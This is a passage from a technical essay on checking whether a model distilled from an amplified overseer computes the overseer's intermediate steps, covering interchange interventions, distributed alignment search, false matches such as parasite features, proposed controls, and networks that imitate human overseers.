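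Nobody appears to have published such a test for an amplified overseer. The methods exist, but researchers developed them for other networks and algorithms. In the nearest study, by Liang and Pan, swapping an intermediate value between two runs of a network trained on written steps often changed its answer to match. Those steps came from a formula and involved no person or calls to a second model. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also intervenes on the hidden thoughts of such models, replacing one and recomputing all the later ones. Each variable in that experiment is the model's own state at a given step, so the experiment doesn't compare the model with an outside record of how the task should go.

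### Turning a transcript into an algorithm

A transcript of one run doesn't determine the algorithm. Suppose the transcript for `0**1**` gives S0 = 2, S1 = −1 and a total of 1. H may have added the two sub-answers, but H could also have ignored S1 and subtracted 1 from S0. To predict what a swap will do, researchers need to know how H would have combined other sub-answers. In the wildcard sum, code takes the place of H and specifies the rule total = S0 + S1.

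They also need a rule for choosing S0. It could be the correct sum over the first half or the answer X gave when the overseer asked. If X made mistakes, X's own answers are the better choice, because otherwise a distilled model that had learned those mistakes would seem to fail.

A set of variables with a rule for each is called a causal model. An interchange intervention runs such a model on one input, the base b, but gives one variable V the value it takes on another input, the source s:

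IntInv(M, b, s, V) = M with V set to V(s), run on b

M can be the algorithm A or the network N. No part of the network carries the label S0, so researchers need an alignment map Π, which says that the activations Π(V) correspond to the variable V. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under that map, if the same swap gives the same output in both for every base and every source:

IntInv(A, b, s, V) = IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))

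Real networks rarely match every time. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they do:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[IntInv(A, b, s, V) = IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))]

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and 1[...] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used these definitions for an algorithm with one intermediate variable. The pattern `0**1**` alone allows almost two quadrillion pairs of inputs, so in practice researchers test a random sample.

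*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal treatment of the theory, counts purely behavioural tests as a special case in which the algorithm has only an input and an output. Every wildcard network that always gives the right total passes such a test. Adding S0 and S1 to the algorithm as variables makes the test harder to pass.

### Swapping one sub-answer

This example uses two functions, the base and the source, for the pattern `0**1**`. The base equals 1 on 000101 and 000110, and −1 on 010101. The source equals −1 on 000100, 000101 and 001101, and 1 on 010100, 010110, 011100 and 011101. Each function is 0 on every string not listed for it. The table also gives T0, the sum over strings that end in 0, and T1, the sum over strings that end in 1.

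| Run | S0 | S1 | T0 | T1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | −3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Researchers would take the activations that the map assigns to S0 in the source run and patch them into the base run. The algorithm takes −3 from the source and −1 from the base, so it predicts −3 + (−1) = −4.

The two runs have the same total, which makes −4 a useful prediction. The network answers 1 if the swap has no effect or if it accidentally carries over the source's whole answer. Copying can't produce −4, so the network has to combine part of one run with part of the other. Swapping S1 instead should give 2 + 4 = 6.

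Even quite a few matches could be luck, so any score needs a baseline. If researchers drew every value of f at random from −1, 0 and 1, a swap that did nothing would still match the algorithm on about 12% of pairs, because S0 would happen to be the same in both runs.

Another useful control is to swap in a source with a different function but the same S0, which should leave the answer unchanged. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) used a control of this kind on networks that pass their activations through the same layers several times. The task was to follow a chain of ten facts, each leading from one entity to the next. Swapping in a different intermediate entity could steer the final answer. When the swapped-in entity was the same but the network had reached it by another route, the answer stayed the same in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases. The network seems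 to have used the entity rather than the route that led to it.

### A correct network that fails the test

Suppose a network splits on the last star. By some layer, it has reduced the sixteen values to T0 and T1, which it then adds, always getting the right total. If researchers swap the activation for T0, thinking it represents S0, the network adds the source's 2 to the base's 0 and answers 2 instead of −4. On random pairs, this swap would match the algorithm about 12% of the time, no better than a swap that did nothing.

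Changing the map wouldn't fix this at that layer, because T0 and T1 don't determine S0. A second source, which equals 1 on 000100 and 000110, −1 on 000101 and 0 elsewhere, has the same T0 and T1 as the first, so it produces the same activations. But its S0 is 1, so the algorithm now predicts 1 + (−1) = 0 instead of −4, and no map can produce both answers from the same activations.

So failing the test means that the network doesn't take the overseer's step at that layer, though its answers could still be right or wrong. Researchers can then test a different algorithm, total = T0 + T1. In this case it would pass, and they would learn how the network works.

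Trained networks may not follow any one rule so neatly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the small version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z), which it learned to do perfectly. They then tested whether it started with X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z. Up to layer 4 of 12, they could find all three numbers separately. By layer 11, the network held only the complete sum. In between, each partial sum passed some swaps and failed others. X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use Z while it processes Y.

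Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. They therefore let different algorithms cover different inputs. A greedy procedure gives each algorithm the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a chosen IIA, and the leftover inputs go to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps. In a second task, on true-or-false logic with 64 possible inputs, one such combination covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each of its algorithms covered less than half on its own.

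A distilled model could be mixed in the same way, splitting on the first star for some functions and doing something else for others. An average IIA would not show this, but researchers could find out which questions the model handles as the overseer would by sorting the results by input.

### Finding the alignment map

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method in three stages: propose an algorithm, search for activations that might correspond to its variables, and test each candidate with interchange interventions. The overseer's transcript already supplies much of the algorithm needed for the first stage. The paper's main experiment tested two networks on sentence pairs built from a known tree of logical steps. A network based on BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly followed the tree, while an older type of network reached only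 46% and showed no sign of following it.

The search was slow because researchers had to try one location after another. It could also miss a variable that the network spreads over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

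- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

Suppose researchers assume that h₁ stands for x₁. They run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with 0.60, its value on (1, 1). The algorithm takes x₁ = 1 from the source and x₂ = 1 from the base, and predicts "true". The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". The test fails only because the map is wrong. The two units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and if researchers undo the rotation before the swap, the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction every time.

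Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. If h_b and h_s are the activations at some layer on the base and the source, the swap is

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

R is a table of numbers whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rᵀh_s gives the source's activations along those directions, and Rᵀh_b gives the base's. The formula replaces the base's values with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. The search starts with a random R, performs swaps, compares the outputs with the algorithm's and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs that the search hasn't used.

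The same 2023 work tried this on a network that received four items, w, x, y and z, and had to output whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" were both true or both false. The search found directions for the two comparisons that gave an IIA of 100%.

### Two tests on language models

In the same year, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a larger model in *Interpretability at Scale*. The model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, for instance, it should accept $3.50 and reject $9.50.

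They proposed four algorithms. All four give the right answer every time, so their outputs can't be used to tell them apart. The table gives each algorithm's highest IIA across the layers and positions they searched. Alpaca itself was right 85% of the time.

| Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
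| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper limit? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca therefore seems to check the limits. The midpoint algorithm scored 0.70, but random directions already gave about 0.60. The evidence for the limits also held up when the range changed: directions that Wu and colleagues found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well for $2.51 to $5.51. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with two limits still reached 0.71, so the model may have used much the same procedure and narrowly missed the right answer.

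Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The IIA fell to zero when they changed the instructions or used another random model. That drop is a good reason to repeat any successful test under new conditions.

A failed search is harder to interpret. The network may not compute the variable, or it may store it in a form that no set of straight directions can capture. Also, researchers can only test algorithms they have thought of. The transcript helps with this, but only for the overseer's own algorithm.

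*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used the method on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, so one might have expected it to move six places around the circle instead.

To test this, they moved the relevant activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, such swaps produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. The model had even computed the right sum for many questions it got wrong. For example, it often fails to name the month twenty months after October, but for questions like this the swap revealed the correct sum (here 30) in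 63% of cases.

A similar swap might work for the overseer. When X answers the sub-question `00*1**` on its own, S0 is its final answer. Researchers could copy the activations from that run into a run on `0**1**`, at the place where the map locates S0. If the total changed as the algorithm predicts, they would have linked one of the overseer's actual messages to a step inside the distilled model. A failure would be less informative, because the network might store a partial sum in a different form from a final answer.

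### Training the network to pass

Designers could also use the swaps during distillation. In interchange intervention training, the method of Geiger and colleagues' 2022 work, they choose the algorithm and the map first, then adjust the network until its swaps agree with the algorithm's. The training minimises

Σ_b Σ_s Loss(IntInv(A, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

X would run on both of our functions, receive the source's activations for S0 in the middle of the base run, and learn to answer −4. If the total loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This training requires the later layers to use S0, which a network trained only to hold S0 in some activations might not do.

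Geiger and colleagues illustrate the effect with another small "both inputs true" network, where h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1, and it is right on all four inputs. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 match the algorithm, an IIA of 81.25%. One of the failures takes h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1). The algorithm outputs "true", but the network outputs "false" because 0.45 + 0.5 is only 0.95. After a single training update, all 32 swaps matched, and the network still answered all four inputs correctly.

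They also tried three larger tasks. In one, the network saw four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three it had to name. On all three, interchange intervention training did better than the alternatives they tested, both in matching the algorithm and in handling new combinations.

The overseer's steps may be a poor way for a distilled model to solve the problem in one pass, and Christiano and colleagues wanted the model to be free to find a better one. If the question is about some property of a molecule, the overseer might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics step by step, whereas a network might learn to predict the property directly from the structure. Forcing the network to reproduce the simulation could make an easy task very hard.

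Some of the steps in the 2018 experiments don't make sense inside a single pass. To find the first point on the shortest route from x to y, H starts by asking X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are next to x, H compares distances and keeps the closer one. This can improve X's answers over many rounds of training. But within a single pass, X can't use its own finished answer as a step towards that answer, so designers would have to leave this part of the transcript out.

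But imposing steps can also help. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers. Networks that saw only questions and answers got less than 1% right, and making the network larger didn't help. A network trained with written steps that were gradually removed got 100%. Inside that network, the researchers could read a running total for each column of the multiplication. For example, in 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8 and the tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network has to write 0 and carry 1.

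Bai and colleagues then trained a network without any written steps but added a penalty unless a simple probe could read these running totals from its activations. The penalty didn't involve swaps, so it rewarded the network for holding the totals but not directly for using them. Still, the network learned to multiply, which it had failed to do when trained on answers alone.

Whether designers should impose a step therefore depends on the step. The running total is useful for nearly any method of long multiplication. Splitting on the first star is arbitrary but does little harm, since a network has to combine the sixteen values somehow. Designers could impose S0 and S1 and let the network compute each half by any method. Requiring all the smaller sums in the tree as well would leave it much less choice of method.

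### When the overseer is a person

All of this gets harder when H is a person. Code can compute the prediction of −4 with no effort, but with a person, researchers have to change a sub-answer, show H the edited version and wait for a new final answer. If each prediction takes ten minutes, 1,000 predictions take about 167 hours. The search for a map also needs additional examples, separate from those used for the final test.

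People also leave steps out of the transcript. Suppose H reads the sub-answers about two transit designs, remembers that a line like the first one was always late in another city, and rejects the first design without writing down why. H may not even know that the memory was the reason. An algorithm taken from the transcript would have variables for cost, usefulness and risk, but none for the memory. A distilled model might learn to penalise designs like the first one, and the test couldn't show whether it did so for the same reason as H.

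An interchange intervention also needs the same variable in both runs. People split questions in different ways, so one run may include a cost comparison while the other has none to swap in. Researchers could group the transcripts by how H split the question and test one algorithm for each group, much as Pîslar and colleagues divided up inputs. But a network that learned from all the groups may not follow any of these algorithms.

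Another problem is that the transcript is in prose. S0 is a whole number between −8 and 8, so it is easy to tell whether two of its values are equal. A sub-answer about transit might read, "The tram is cheaper to build, but its maintenance costs are uncertain and depend on how much of the track runs through the old town." It isn't obvious whether this is one variable or three, or when another sentence would count as having the same value. One of the sub-questions that Christiano and colleagues suggest for this example is to search for possible problems with each design. The search could find none or a dozen, so even the number of variables would change from run to run.

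Swapped prose may not fit its new surroundings either. A sentence about the tram makes no sense in a run that compares two bus routes. The sources would have to be about similar pairs of designs, which limits the number of possible swaps.

The most practical option is probably to pick one narrow fact that nearly every transcript settles, such as which of the two designs costs less overall. This fact has two possible values, like the yes-or-no variables in the Alpaca study. Researchers could collect pairs of questions where the fact differs, ask H what the recommendation would be if only this fact changed, and look for activations in the distilled model that have the same effect when swapped. A good match would be evidence that the model uses the cost comparison as H does, though it wouldn't test the rest of H's reasoning.

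## If the model passes that comparison, how much does it prove?

A pass means researchers found places in the model's activations where swaps change the answer as the overseer's algorithm predicts. But they found those places by training an alignment map, the rule that matches activations to the algorithm's variables, until the swaps worked, so the success may come partly from the map rather than the network.

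Researchers who plant an algorithm in a network can check whether their test identifies it. With a distilled model, they have only the transcript, which gives them one procedure to look for. They don't independently know which procedure the model uses, so a false match would look the same to them as a true one.

### Maps that do the computing themselves

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations, so it can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Networks may store some variables in other ways, and the definition of causal abstraction allows for this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task, provided that:

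1. someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended
2. no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
3. at every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it
4. the network has enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer
5. the network gets every answer right.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In the wildcard sum, suppose a network adds all sixteen values at once and researchers are looking for S0. By the second assumption, the network's activations identify the function f, so a complicated enough map can compute S0 from them and store it as a separate number. In our earlier example, the researchers replace the base's 2 with the source's −3. The map then has to turn the result back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer −4, so the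 researchers can build the map to produce those. The map has found S0 and added it to S1, and the network has only output the answer.

The network that splits on the last star seemed safe from this because it had the same activations for two functions with the same T0 and T1, which breaks the second assumption. But real networks may rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input different activations.

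They also trained flexible maps to see what happens in practice. One task, from the 2023 work on distributed alignment search, was to compare "w equals x" with "y equals z". With straight directions, the match was much worse in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

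In another task, language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm works out which of the two people is giving something, then names the other. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes tested. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps still found a weaker match after training. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

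However, proving that a map exists is different from finding one that works on new inputs. When the maps were tested on names they hadn't been trained on, the match for the largest untrained model disappeared. The trained version of that model still matched perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with straight directions.

The usual reply is to restrict the map to rotations, and a further experiment gives some support for this. The formulas "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always give the same result, but they suggest different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to use the steps of the first formula and others to use those of the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used. With straight directions, the planted algorithm matched perfectly at the layer where they had planted it. The other algorithm reached only about 0.75 in the first group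 of networks and 0.65 in the second, where a swap that did nothing would have scored about 0.5. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared.

Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring straight directions. Straight directions are a reasonable first guess for the wildcard sum, because the total rises by one whenever S0 does. It is harder to say what form a judgment about transit designs should take.

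### Parasite features

Even straight directions can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The unit isn't connected to anything later in the network, so it can't affect the model's answers.

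Suppose researchers test a silly algorithm that picks "is" when the subject is a man and "are" when the subject is a woman. Say the verb direction is at −1 for a singular subject, and the model switches to "are" above 0. The base sentence is about one man and the source sentence is about one woman, so both start at −1. A linear map can read the variable from one direction and write the change to another. Here it reads the gender unit, where the two runs differ by 2, and adds 2 to the verb direction, which rises to +1. The model then outputs "are". The swap has the predicted effect, although gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally.

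The researchers call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated one that steers the output. They proved that a linear map can always make this connection if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough. The conditions are stricter for rotations, because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. In our example, a direction halfway between gender and verb would raise the verb direction by only 1, to exactly 0, so the gap between men and women would have to be larger for this to work.

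To find parasites in real models, the researchers used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia 1B, this let the subject's gender control the verb's number in many layers. In the same test on Qwen2 1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so rotations may find parasites too. For comparison, swaps for real number agreement in Pythia 1B multiplied the odds by about 74.

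Nobody would believe the gender result, but the researchers' other main example could easily have misled someone. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Moving "no carry" from the second sum into the first should therefore lower its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, so finding it with the slightly more flexible map looks like a discovery.

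The researchers then changed the prediction. Instead of 10, they asked for swaps of the carry to change the answer by 1, or 2, or any other number up to 9. These algorithms make no sense, but the maps satisfied every one of them at least 96.6% of the time. In another check, they removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly seems to need them. (Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive. Llama may also compute a carry somewhere else, in a form that the map didn't find.)

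A distilled model could contain a parasite of this kind. Transformers add each layer's output to the existing activations instead of replacing them, so old information often remains after the network last uses it. Suppose a network splits on the last star but still carries an unused copy of the sixteen values. A linear map can add up the first eight values in that copy to get S0, then add any change in S0 to T0. In our example, S0 falls by 5, so T0 falls from 1 to −4. T1 is 0, and the network answers −4, as the overseer's algorithm predicts. The same map works for every pair of functions, even though the network splits the pattern the wrong way.

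### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers have argued about a similar problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, describes a tiny network with three hidden units. The first responds to the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is normally inactive, and the third carries the input's effect to the output. Patching along a direction that combines the first two has the same effect as patching the third. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They suggested removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patching again. If the effect is similar, that is evidence against an illusion.

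Wu and colleagues, who ran the Alpaca test, replied in 2024 that a network's real variables can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. If so, using such a direction doesn't prove an error. Parasite features strengthen the original worry because they can occur without an inactive direction, as with the verb direction, which the model uses all the time.

The way researchers train the map can also exaggerate its results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with copying everything at the same location from one run to the other. Across six small language models, the learned direction had significantly more effect than the full copy at 16,489 of 18,221 locations, even though a direction is only part of what is there.

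A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose the runs differ only in the first coordinate, by 1, and the output is the sum of both coordinates. Copying both coordinates raises the output by 1. A swap along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis raises the first coordinate by 0.854 and the second by 0.354, so the output rises by 1.207. The extra effect comes from changing the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs.

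The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours such directions. At the last state before the output, the learned effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to aim for an effect of the right size, the typical error was about 3%.

### Several algorithms in one network

Another problem is that a real match may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

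They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms, as a test based on the overseer's transcript would. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second", then for "the second but not the first". The researchers tested two algorithms, searching for groups of units that matched each algorithm's variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

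Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

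These counts probably overstate the problem for the overseer. XOR has only four basic inputs and its variables are true or false, so chance matches are easy to find. They are much less likely for S0, which has seventeen possible values. Many of the explanations also differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, which matters less if we only want to know whether the model follows the overseer's steps.

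But the wildcard sum has a similar problem. Take the network that adds up all sixteen values at once, and suppose that one layer holds each value in its own unit. Researchers can define a direction that gives equal weight to the eight units for the first half. In our example, S0 has to fall from 2 to −3, so a swap along this direction lowers each of the eight values by 5/8. If the later layers add fractions the same way they add whole numbers, the total falls from 1 to −4. A rotation is then enough for this network to pass the test on every pair of functions, even though it never computes S0.

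A direction for T0, or for the sum of any eight strings, would also pass at the same layer. Nearly every wildcard network could have such a layer near its input, whatever procedure it uses afterward. Evidence for the overseer's split would have to come from a later layer where a direction for S0 passes and one for T0 fails. By then, the network has combined the sixteen values into two sums and can no longer combine them differently.

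Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could instead ask only that it help people predict and control the network, which was also part of Wu and colleagues' reply about illusions. That may be enough for steering a model, but it is less helpful for checking a distilled one, because two explanations that fit the same tests may predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations.

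### Controls

Each of these problems suggests a control that researchers can run. The table applies them to the wildcard sum.

| Control | What researchers do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong split | Search for T0, or for the sum of eight strings chosen at random | It passes as often as S0 at the same layer |
| Wrong rule | Keep S0, but predict that the total changes by twice as much as S0 (−9 instead of −4) | The map can satisfy this too |
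| Untrained network | Repeat the search on a network with random weights | It scores well above chance |
| Known procedures | Train one network to add S0 and S1, and another to add T0 and T1 | The test can't tell them apart |
| Fresh inputs | Test the map on kinds of functions that the search didn't use | The score falls |
| Removal | In ordinary runs, hold the direction that the map reads for S0 at its average | The answers stay correct |
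| Full copy | Use functions that differ only in the first half, and copy everything at the location | The learned swap has a larger effect than the full copy |
| Specific errors | Predict which functions the model will get wrong | Its errors occur elsewhere |

No single control catches everything. Testing on fresh names exposed the false match in the untrained Pythia model, but fresh inputs don't expose parasites. In one of the experiments on parasite features, the map made Llama's judgment of a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. The map still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on words that weren't in its training data. The excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured also persisted in all 13 cases where they tested one task on new sentence templates. The full copy wouldn't catch the parasite in our last-star network, because that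 parasite changes the total by exactly the right amount. Removing the unused copy of the values would catch it, because the network would still answer correctly afterward.

The network may still be faithful even if a wrong split or rule passes. It might really add S0 and S1 but carry leftover information that a flexible map could turn into T0. In that case, the map is too flexible, and the researchers should restrict it and repeat the whole test. To choose the restriction, they can try maps on networks whose procedures they planted themselves. If a kind of map can't tell two of these procedures apart, they have no reason to trust its result on the distilled model.

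Predicting specific errors, unlike the other controls, doesn't require changing the network. Suppose the model answers 6 when a half-pattern adds up to 7. If it uses the same sums for the whole pattern, its total should be one too low whenever S0 or S1 is 7. A network that splits on the last star should instead make these errors when T0 or T1 is 7.

We can choose a function that separates the two. Let f be 0 on 000100 and on all eight strings in the second half, and 1 on the other seven strings in the first half. Then S0 is 7 and S1 is 0, but T0 is 3 and T1 is 4. A network that splits on the first star should output 6, and one that splits on the last star should output 7. A parasite can't fake this result because there is no swap to exploit. The test works only if the error is in the partial sum, because a network that misreads a single value will get both the half and the whole wrong, whatever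 procedure it uses. A very accurate model may also make too few errors to test.

### What a pass supports after the controls

If a distilled model matches the overseer's algorithm on 98% of swaps and passes all of these controls, we can reasonably conclude that, on functions like the tested ones, it computes the two half-sums by a certain layer and adds them afterwards. These results would be much stronger evidence than matching answers, and they would rule out the other procedures the researchers tested at that layer.

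Passing the comparison doesn't show how the model found S0, or that it splits longer patterns in the same way. The remaining 2% could be noise, or a particular kind of function that the model handles differently. The model might also have a second route to the answer that takes over when the first one fails. And it may be using a procedure that nobody thought to test, but that makes the same predictions as the overseer's on every swap so far.

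Some of the controls take little extra work, even when the overseer is a person. In the transit example, researchers would look for activations that represent which design costs less and check that swapping them changes the recommendation. As a control, they could search for a variable that H would never use, such as which design's name comes first in the alphabet. H doesn't have to answer any more questions for this, because the researchers make up the rule themselves. If a map can make alphabetical order determine the recommendation too, the result for cost means very little.

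They could also look for pairs of designs where the model answers wrongly when asked directly which one costs less. If it uses cost as H does, its recommendation should shift towards the design it mistakenly treats as cheaper. A copy of the model from before distillation would be a better untrained comparison than a language model with random weights, which would be too easy to beat because it can't understand the question. If that copy passes just as well, the model may weigh costs as H does, but it didn't learn to do so from the overseer.

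## Can another network stand in for the overseer?

The swap tests compare the distilled model with an algorithm that someone can write down. When H is a person, the most important part of that algorithm is missing, because the transcript doesn't record how H weighs the sub-answers. Researchers could try to replace the missing part with a network, which they can inspect and rerun as often as they like. The candidates are a network that imitates H, the earlier version of X that answered the sub-questions, and the distilled model itself on questions the overseer has already checked.

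### A network that imitates the person

The 2018 experiment already included an imitator, H', which Christiano and colleagues built to save the expert's time. H (in this experiment, a splitting algorithm) answered a sample of questions with X's help. H' learned from those transcripts to predict every decision H made, both which sub-question to ask next and what final answer to give after reading the sub-answers. H' then answered many more questions in H's place, and X trained on those answers. H' was a transformer that could copy symbols from earlier in the transcript. Like H, it never saw the whole table of f.

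So X's actual teacher was Amplify^H'(X), which consists entirely of networks. If researchers found that X adds S0 and S1 the same way Amplify^H'(X) does, they would have compared X with the system that produced its training answers.

But that wouldn't show that H' works like H. For a wildcard pattern with four stars, each half-sum has 17 possible values, so there are 289 pairs, and H' could memorise the totals for the common ones instead of learning to add. Its input doesn't make adding easy, since each whole number has its own symbol and nothing about the symbols for 7 and 8 shows that the numbers are consecutive. Even if f were 1 or −1 at random on every string, S0 and S1 would both be 8 only about once in 65,536 questions. H' learned this task from 10,000 calls to H, so it would probably never have seen that pair and could get 8 + 8 wrong even if it agreed with H on every recorded transcript.

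Here, researchers could test H' on all 289 pairs. When H is a person, there is no complete list of cases to test, and Christiano and colleagues expected that imitating H on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

### How well do networks imitate people?

The model Centaur gives some idea of what such an imitator would be like. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, and trained them on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

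Binz and colleagues also asked whether Centaur's internals had become more like people's. They used brain scans of 94 people playing a two-step decision game, and fitted regressions that predicted the activity of each brain region from the model's activations. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity consistently better than the original Llama's. On scans of people reading sentences, a task far from Centaur's training, the correlation rose by only 0.007 on average, and no single layer showed a significant gain.

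Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that this reflects the task rather than a shared mechanism. Anyone playing the game has to track things like the last choice and its reward, and so does any model that predicts the next choice. A regression can therefore link the player and the model even if they decide in completely different ways. They add that Binz and colleagues had to fit a separate regression for every person and region. Like a successful probe, a good regression doesn't show how the model uses the information.

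An imitator of H also has to do more than predict H's choices. When H' replaces H, it reads the answers to its own sub-questions, so one odd question can affect everything after it. Researchers disagree about how well Centaur performs when it continues from its own choices. Binz and colleagues let it play a gambling task by itself and found that it explored about as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used the same kind of task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur predicted people's choices well but struggled to reproduce that pattern in its own play.

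*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people and models go about a task, such as how often they repeat a choice that has just paid off. Leading AI agents scored about as well as people on 13 of 30 short tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the scores was barely better than guessing at distinguishing agents from people (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With the process measures, it reached 0.88.

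On the three tasks where Rmus and colleagues could test Centaur, its process measures differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the agents. The researchers then trained other models to match these measures directly, which cut the gap to 0.22. On a different task, the gap for those models was 0.66, no better than for models trained only on people's choices. All of these measures come from behaviour, so even a gap of zero wouldn't establish a shared mechanism.

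Some critics suspected that Centaur mostly continues the pattern of a participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training fourteen smaller models on the same data and then hiding parts of the prompt. The smaller models used the content of the task, since hiding what participants saw and the feedback they got removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance.

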